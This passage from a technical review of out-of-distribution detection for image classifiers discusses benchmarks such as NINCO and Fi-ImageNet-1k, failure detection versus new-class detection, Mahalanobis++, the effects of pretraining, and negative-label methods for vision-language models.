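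Noda and colleagues tested nine detectors based on CLIP. Adding the shifted images lowered every detector's AUROC, by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The best, NegPrompt, fell from 80.95% to 75.14%. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two tests. For these detectors, then, the choice of classes affected the ranking more than the change of style did. The paper also reports larger losses for detectors adapted with a few training images, but the averages, 5.9 points against 5.3 for the others, are too close to show much, and the detector with the largest loss received no such images.

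The third benchmark uses changes that occur in practice. In satellite photographs of buildings and land use, the shifted images were taken in a later year, and all nine detectors scored between 51% and 57%. In wildlife photographs, the shifted images were taken at a new camera location, and scores ranged from 58% to 79%. CLIP without adaptation classified only 8% to 15% of the wildlife images correctly, so it gave the detectors little useful information.

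Some newer detectors are designed to ignore harmless variation while still detecting small differences between classes. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides an object into named parts, blurs everything outside each part and scores the parts separately. The method also checks whether the parts fit together, since a cup and a basket may both have handles but in different places. It cut false positives by about 55% on a benchmark of bird species, though that result is about fine differences between classes, not changes in style.

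### What should a detector flag?

Full-spectrum testing assumes that a detector should accept a known object however it looks. Zhang and colleagues appeal to human judgement and also argue that if a detector flagged known objects for looking different, a system that refuses to classify flagged images would throw away correct answers. *ClusterMine* (2025) likewise describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift.

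The standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 54.35% of the full-spectrum ID images. It gets 76.18% of the ordinary ones right, so its accuracy on the shifted ones must be about 35%. A detector with a perfect full-spectrum score would accept all 95,000 ID images, including the 46% that the classifier mislabels.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore want detectors to reject the classifier's errors, whatever causes them. If Ω(x) is the true answer for an input x, the scope of a classifier f is

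D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

and a perfect monitor rejects everything outside it. This definition avoids having to decide when an altered image becomes OOD. As they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, with no obvious point at which the pictures stopped being in-distribution.

They also simulated a flawless OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. Across 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because it accepted the ID images that the classifier got wrong. That figure depends on the tests containing many OOD images. If a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy receives 9,900 ID images and 100 OOD images, it makes 2,376 errors on the ID images and 100 on the OOD ones. The flawless detector catches only the 100 OOD errors, or 4% of the total.

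*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that OOD researchers often promise to prevent classification errors but then measure something else. An AUROC for detecting errors has its own weakness, because a method that changes the classifier also changes which images count as errors. A worse classifier could score higher by making extra mistakes that are easy to detect.

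They recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) instead. It is the average of the error rates on the most confident image, the two most confident images, and so on up to the full set. If one of four images is misclassified and has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06. If it has the highest confidence, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. Lower is better, and both a more accurate classifier and a better confidence ranking reduce it.

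None of the newer methods they tested beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) across the full range of shifts. With a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, for example, max logit had a lower (better) AURC than MSP when the new classes came from Tiny ImageNet (0.270 against 0.321), but a higher one on corrupted images (0.312 against 0.289). Yang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on ImageNet, where MSP had the highest AUROC in all five comparisons when they counted misclassified images as OOD.

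MSP may be even better than it appears in published comparisons. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of a vision transformer's top probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, this lowered MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 94.9% to 85.9%. Using 64-bit numbers solves the problem.

Detecting new classes is still useful for systems that collect training data or learn new categories over time. These systems need to find unfamiliar objects, and flagging a misclassified laptop would only waste an annotator's time. For tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving out misclassified ID images as a compromise. Yang and colleagues do this in the first column of their split results, where MSP leads max logit by 86.9% to 86.3%. So on ImageNet-OOD, much of the disagreement between the two camps is about misclassified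 ID images, which neither camp needs to measure how well a detector finds new classes.

The two goals can also conflict during training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using the same outliers as OpenOOD. The network became better at detecting most of the new-class datasets, but its accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than ten points. Training it to have low confidence on unfamiliar images apparently also lowered its confidence on known objects that look unfamiliar.

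Researchers still define the task in incompatible ways. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats covariate shifts as a detection target because they can make a network's output unreliable, and tests OpenOOD's post-hoc detectors on that basis. Rejecting blurred images of dogs therefore improves a detector's score in that evaluation but lowers it in the full-spectrum test. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned for OOD detection generally do worse at failure detection and develops a separate method for failure detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to vision-based aircraft landing, also separates the two tasks and adopts Guérin and colleagues' idea of a model's scope.

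A detector could also report what kind of shift it has found. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, because different shifts call for different responses. For example, a noisy image may only need denoising, while a new kind of object needs a new label.

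## What large pretrained models changed on near-OOD tests

Training only on ImageNet-1K does little to teach a classifier to distinguish a sea lion from a fur seal. Pretraining on a larger dataset, often with many more classes, can teach the network such fine distinctions, and some of them may remain after fine-tuning on the ID classes.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K to raise the best AUROC from 85% to 96%, with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as OOD. With ten labelled images from each OOD class, the AUROC reached 99%. CLIP scored 94.8% when given only the names of the ID and OOD classes.

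The last two results rely on knowing the OOD classes in advance. The first doesn't, but the pretraining data included labelled images of dogs, cats and frogs, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

### Which kind of pretraining helps

On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining helped by making classifiers more accurate and by producing better features. MSP's error rate fell roughly in line with the gains in accuracy. Networks trained only on ImageNet-1K did about equally well with their best detectors, regardless of accuracy. Most networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better when the detector used their features. One of them, BiT-m, was only 82% accurate, but with ViM it beat every network trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

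More pretraining data wasn't enough by itself to improve near-OOD detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared several versions of the ViT-B transformer using relative Mahalanobis distance. Ordinary supervised training on ImageNet-21K clearly beat CLIP pretraining followed by fine-tuning, even though the CLIP versions were among the most accurate models in the study. Zero-shot CLIP, which classifies from class names alone, did worse than classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K.

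CLIP's results were also mixed in OpenOOD's early tests. Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers of the same size: a transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, zero-shot CLIP, and DINOv2 with a linear layer trained on ImageNet-1K. With MSP and max logit as detectors, CLIP was much better than the ImageNet-1K transformer on far-OOD images but not clearly better on near-OOD ones. DINOv2 was better on both. Zhang and colleagues suspected that CLIP needed a more suitable detector.

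Later detectors have helped CLIP only a little on NINCO. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed LogitGap, which sorts the logits from largest to smallest and computes

LogitGap(x) = z₁ − (z₂ + … + z_N)/(N − 1)

LogitGap uses a large gap between the top logit and the next-highest ones as a sign that an image is ID. Leaving out the lowest logits removes noise from classes unrelated to the image. With zero-shot CLIP, the AUROC on NINCO was 73.6% for MCM and 76.5% for the better version of LogitGap. A ResNet-50 with relative Mahalanobis distance had reached 85.0% in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests.

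Part of CLIP's difficulty probably comes from the number of classes. When Liang and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet classes as ID, MCM's AUROC on NINCO rose to 89.8%. An unfamiliar object is more likely to match one of 1,000 class names fairly well than one of 100.

### Mahalanobis++

Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K didn't guarantee good results either. Müller and Hein compared two transformers pretrained on it, using plain Mahalanobis distance on NINCO. A ViT-B with 84.5% accuracy accepted 31.3% of the OOD images as in-distribution, while a SwinV2-B with 87.1% accuracy accepted 58.2%.

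They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class's features followed a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, nearly all their lengths would be close to

√(tr Σ + ‖μ‖²)

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. The ViT-B roughly fits this pattern, but SwinV2's lengths vary far more, both within classes and between them. Images with long feature vectors get large Mahalanobis distances whether they are ID or OOD, and images with short ones get small distances. When Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images, detection improved. Shortening them made it worse.

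Mahalanobis++ therefore scales every feature vector h to length 1,

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances.

In a two-dimensional example, a class has mean (10, 0) and variance 4 in each direction. An ID image at (16, 0) points in the same direction as the mean but has a longer vector, so its squared distance is 36/4 = 9. An OOD image at (8.7, 5) points 30 degrees away, but its squared distance is only about 6.7, so the plain detector ranks it as more in-distribution. After scaling, only the ID image lies on the class direction.

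Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR@95 on NINCO to 18.4% with a larger convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-L. The problem with feature length also helps explain why a ConvNeXt with plain Mahalanobis distance accepted every all-black, all-white and all-grey image in tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues. Such images often produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors.

By July 2026, Mahalanobis++ had become a baseline for newer work. De la Jara and colleagues added a second signal to it, based on how an image's features change from layer to layer. A small network learns to predict each layer's features from those of the previous layer, and large prediction errors suggest that the image is OOD. Across 38 models and four OpenOOD benchmarks, the addition lowered FPR@95 by an average of 4.3 points. It helped in every CIFAR comparison, but on ImageNet-1K it helped only 27 of the 38 models. It was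 least reliable on the hardest near-OOD sets.

### Scores on the older sets in September 2026

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues published scores for a range of models on most of the popular ImageNet test sets. The most accurate classifier they tested, EVA02-L, is a transformer with 305 million parameters. It first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, then was trained on ImageNet-21K labels and finally on ImageNet-1K. DINOv3-7B, with 6.7 billion parameters, learned its features without labels, and only its last layer was trained on ImageNet-1K.

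Each cell gives FPR@95 and then AUROC, in percent. The ResNet-50 uses different weights from OpenOOD's.

| Test set | OpenOOD v1.5 group | ResNet-50 | DINOv3-7B | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | far | 31.4 / 93.8 | 1.4 / 99.6 | 1.2 / 99.8 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 44.9 / 91.9 | 8.6 / 97.9 | 5.8 / 98.8 |
| Textures | far | 33.7 / 91.2 | 22.4 / 94.5 | 21.2 / 94.1 |
| NINCO | near | 59.4 / 86.5 | 18.1 / 96.0 | 16.9 / 96.7 |
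| SSB-hard | near | 73.1 / 78.3 | 51.4 / 85.5 | 33.1 / 92.7 |
| ImageNet-O | none | 69.2 / 79.5 | 30.6 / 92.6 | 18.0 / 95.8 |
| ImageNet-OOD | none | 64.1 / 85.6 | 38.4 / 90.0 | 18.8 / 96.2 |

EVA02-L's average AUROC is 94.7% on OpenOOD's near-OOD datasets and 97.6% on its far-OOD datasets, a gap of 2.9 points. The ResNet-50's gap is 9.9 points.

These are best-case figures, because Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors and reported the best one separately for each dataset and metric. For EVA02-L's FPR@95, Mahalanobis++ worked best on NINCO, ImageNet-O and Textures, while ViM worked best on SSB-hard and iNaturalist. A deployed system, limited to one detector, would probably do somewhat worse.

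Textures, a far-OOD set in OpenOOD, is now harder than NINCO for both large models. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found training-class objects, which a detector should accept, in about a quarter of the Textures images they sampled. With those images removed from the sample, EVA02-L's FPR@95 falls from 21.2% to 9.7%, well below its figure for NINCO. The difficulty of Textures therefore doesn't mean that surface patterns have become harder to tell from ImageNet's objects.

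The same problem inflates the figure for SSB-hard, where Bitterwolf and colleagues found training-class objects in 42% of their sample. EVA02-L still accepts 24.0% of the 208 images left after cleaning. The exact figure is uncertain with so few images, but related classes clearly remain harder for this model than most of the far-OOD data.

### Are the OOD classes still new to the model?

A fur seal is OOD for an ImageNet-1K classifier regardless of pretraining, but pretraining affects what we can infer from a good score. SSB-hard, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD all take their images from ImageNet-21K, so EVA02-L's pretraining very probably included labelled examples of the same classes. A high score on these sets may show only that the network kept a distinction it had already learned from labels. It is weaker evidence of how the network would treat an object that no one had labelled.

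Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether ImageNet-21K pretraining helps more with the NINCO classes that also appear in ImageNet-21K, and found no substantial difference. Their best detector still failed to flag Galápagos fur seals as out-of-distribution, even though ImageNet-21K covers them under "fur seal".

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, found a strong effect that depended on the labels. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, froze them and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10. One OOD set was CIFAR-100. The other contained new images from 30 of the ImageNet classes used in pretraining. The table gives MSP's results:

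| Network and pretraining | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with labels | 90.7 | 88.3 | 95.8 |
| ResNet-50, without labels (SwAV) | 91.9 | 85.0 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo v2) | 90.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Small ViT, with labels | 92.5 | 90.7 | 98.2 |
| Small ViT, without labels (DINO) | 92.3 | 86.1 | 80.0 |

All the networks were pretrained on the same ImageNet classes, but only those trained with labels detected these classes well. Miyai and colleagues explain that supervised training pulls images of a class into a tight cluster, which tends to fall outside the regions that the new last layer assigns to the ID classes. Without labels, the images are more scattered, and some fall inside those regions. For networks pretrained without labels, they recommend a detector such as KNN that works directly on the features and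 ignores the new layer's decision boundaries.

Their experiment doesn't include a network pretrained on ImageNet with the OOD classes removed. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) made that comparison for a related task, sorting unlabelled images into known and new classes. Removing the new classes from a ResNet-50's pretraining data barely changed the results. But that test used a small collection of office objects and measured classification accuracy, so the result may not carry over to OOD detection.

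In the September 2026 scores, DINOv3-7B, which was trained without ImageNet-21K labels, almost matches EVA02-L on NINCO, where only one of the 64 classes comes from ImageNet-21K. On the three sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, it accepts 12 to 20 percentage points more of the OOD images than EVA02-L does. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested four other classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels. All four have a higher AUROC than DINOv3-7B on SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, but three of them do worse than it on NINCO.

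One would expect this pattern if labelled examples of the test classes raised the scores. It isn't proof, because DINOv3-7B also differs in size and architecture, and only its last layer was trained on ImageNet-1K. Li and colleagues saw something similar with MSP across 54 models. Among the more accurate ones, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD varied a lot with the pretraining data, even when accuracy hardly changed. Broader pretraining could also produce better features, which would explain some of the gain without any overlap.

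Until someone pretrains matching networks with and without the test classes, NINCO is the safer test of how a pretrained model handles new objects, although it also has some overlap, as with the fur seal.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k: images that fooled people

Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a new test from ImageNet's labelling errors. Another project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any ImageNet-1K class. Some of these show objects that never belonged in the dataset, such as a Denison barb (a striped freshwater fish) that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

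A missing label doesn't prove that an image is OOD, so annotators reviewed all 2,597. For each image they had:

- a description by GPT-5.4, which could either choose an ImageNet-1K class or name something else;
- the results of a reverse image search;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the ImageNet-1K classes that a vision–language model ranked closest to the image;
- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often confused with the original label.

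Two annotators judged every image independently. They counted it as OOD only if they could name its subject and saw no training-class object anywhere in it. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

They accepted 655 images as OOD, covering 522 different subjects. Another 962 showed a training class, and the remaining 980 were too ambiguous to use. Fewer than half of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as outside ImageNet-1K were accepted.

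About 55% of the accepted images show something closely related to their original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. The rest show things less closely related to their labels, such as a cloud-filled sky labelled "wool" and a small waterfall labelled "valley" in ImageNet.

The set, called Fi-ImageNet-1k, avoids two problems of earlier tests. Its images were collected in the same way as the ID images, so detectors can rely less on differences in style. It also consists of images that people checked and accepted under the wrong labels when ImageNet was built, whereas ImageNet-O consists of one classifier's mistakes. The images are therefore unusually misleading, and a score on them doesn't measure how often a detector fails on ordinary photographs of tayras or diesel locomotives.

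EVA02-L had an FPR@95 of 65.0% and an AUROC of 84.2% on this set, again with the best detector for each metric. DINOv3-7B had the lowest FPR@95 of the 30 classifiers, at 64.4%, so even the strongest models still accept most of the OOD images. The ResNet-50 had an FPR@95 of 80.2%. Pretraining helped here too, but not by much. In seven pairs of otherwise similar models, the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an FPR@95 4.7 points lower on average.

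EVA02-L's figure comes from only 655 images, but its standard error of about 1.9 points is small next to the 48-point gap from NINCO. The choice of metric matters more than this sampling error. On IN-1K-OOD, a set of 50,000 images from random ImageNet-21K classes, EVA02-L has a much lower FPR@95 of 48.2%, but its AUROC of 83.3% is slightly worse than on Fi-ImageNet-1k. This is partly because some IN-1K-OOD images contain objects from the training classes, and EVA02-L's AUROC rises to 91.3% on a cleaned sample.

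### Negative labels

Vision–language models can use information that an ordinary classifier lacks, namely the names of things an image might show instead of a training class. NegLabel's extra vocabulary supplies such names, called negative labels. Let h(x) be the model's vector for an image and t its vector for a name, both scaled to length 1. The match between them is

a(x, t) = exp( h(x)·t / 0.01 )

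With ID names t_c and negative names u_m, the score is the ID names' share of the total match:

s(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / ( Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, u_m) )

Suppose the picture of the Denison barb has a similarity h(x)·t of 0.30 with "electric ray" and no other ID name noticeably affects the score. If the negative list includes "Denison barb", with a similarity of 0.33, its match is exp(3) ≈ 20 times as strong as the match with "electric ray". The score is then about 1/21, or 5%, and the detector rejects the image. If the closest negative name is instead "bicycle pump", with a similarity of 0.10, its match is negligible and the score stays near 100%.

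NegLabel normally takes these unrelated words from WordNet. They work for distant objects but are unlikely to include a close relative of a training class. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5.4 to name 20 visually similar sibling classes for each ImageNet-1K class and removed any that were already training classes, which left about 19,600 names.

The table gives FPR@95, averaged over eight vision–language models. The last row uses the true names of the OOD classes, which no real system would have.

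| Negative names | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 79.7 | 60.9 | 41.8 |
| WordNet | 74.6 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| Generated siblings | 58.6 | 50.4 | 40.4 |
| WordNet and siblings | 58.8 | 40.7 | 5.2 |
| True OOD names | 13.8 | 5.3 | not tested |

The sibling names help most on Fi-ImageNet-1k, but they barely help on iNaturalist's plants without the WordNet list. A system that may receive both near-OOD and far-OOD images needs both sibling names and WordNet names. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the vision–language model SigLIP2 with sibling names has an FPR@95 of 51.3%, lower than that of any of the 30 classifiers. On NINCO, the average vision–language model performs far worse than EVA02-L, even with the combined list.

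Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models' features are good enough and that the bottleneck is finding the right names. The drop from 58.6% to 13.8% shows that the models can match most of these images to the correct name. But the task is easier than it would be in practice, because each of the 522 true names belongs to some image in the test. A practical list needs many names that will never be relevant, and some of those will match ID images. Adding more siblings stopped helping at between 20 and 40 names per class. With all the generated names, about 74 per class, FPR@95 rose to 60.9%.

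The annotation process may also favour the models. Annotators could see GPT-5.4's suggestion, and they discarded images they couldn't name. The remaining images are probably easier for a model to name than the 980 discarded ones.

### Do the training labels contain the same errors?

Fi-ImageNet-1k makes up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation images. ImageNet's training images come from the same collection process, so they probably contain similar mistakes. At the same rate, about 16,000 of the 1.2 million training images would show objects from outside the 1,000 classes. These may include several photographs of Denison barbs labeled "electric ray", which would train a classifier to accept other Denison barbs.

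This objection affects what the test measures. The images are OOD by their true labels, but they come from the same distribution as the ID images, including the errors. A detector that learns only from the training images and their labels may have no basis for separating a diesel locomotive from the electric ones.

Wrong training labels can't be the whole explanation, though. The eight vision–language models weren't fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, yet without negative names they accept even more of the images than the classifiers do. Even on the images that aren't close relatives of their original label, MCM's average FPR@95 is 75.6%, compared with 60.9% on NINCO. The images themselves must therefore be misleading.

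The objection is probably most serious for the close relatives, where the same confusion could have happened many times during labelling. Rozumnyi and colleagues don't report a test of it, but one could remove the mislabelled training images, retrain a classifier and see how much its FPR@95 improves. Without that test, 65% is a fair measure of how often this system accepts such images, but not of how well its detector would work with correct training labels.

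### Multimodal language models

A user could give a multimodal language model an image and a list of classes and ask whether the image belongs to any of them. Recent detectors use these models less directly, to suggest category names. *Vision Also You Need* gives the model an image and its category and asks for visually similar categories from different domains. For a husky, the example answers in the prompt are a grey wolf, a black stone and a red panda.

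The wording of such a prompt can greatly affect the results. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested almost the same request in another detector, EOE, which asks for a single list of 500 names for the whole dataset. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, FPR@95 was 83.4%, worse than the 79.7% for MCM, which uses no negative names. A prompt that excludes closely related categories leaves out the names this test needs most, and asking for other specific kinds of object lowered FPR@95 to 70.2%.

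The descriptions used to build Fi-ImageNet-1k come closest to a direct test. GPT-5.4 had to choose one of the 1,000 class names or answer that none applied, which is the OOD detection task. Rozumnyi and colleagues used the answers only as evidence for the annotators and published no detection score for them. Scoring those answers now would favour GPT-5.4 over other detectors, because the annotators saw them before deciding which images were OOD. A fair comparison would need images that people had labelled without the model's help. It would also need a confidence score from the model, since a yes-or-no answer gives only one operating point and can't be adjusted to accept 95% of ID images.
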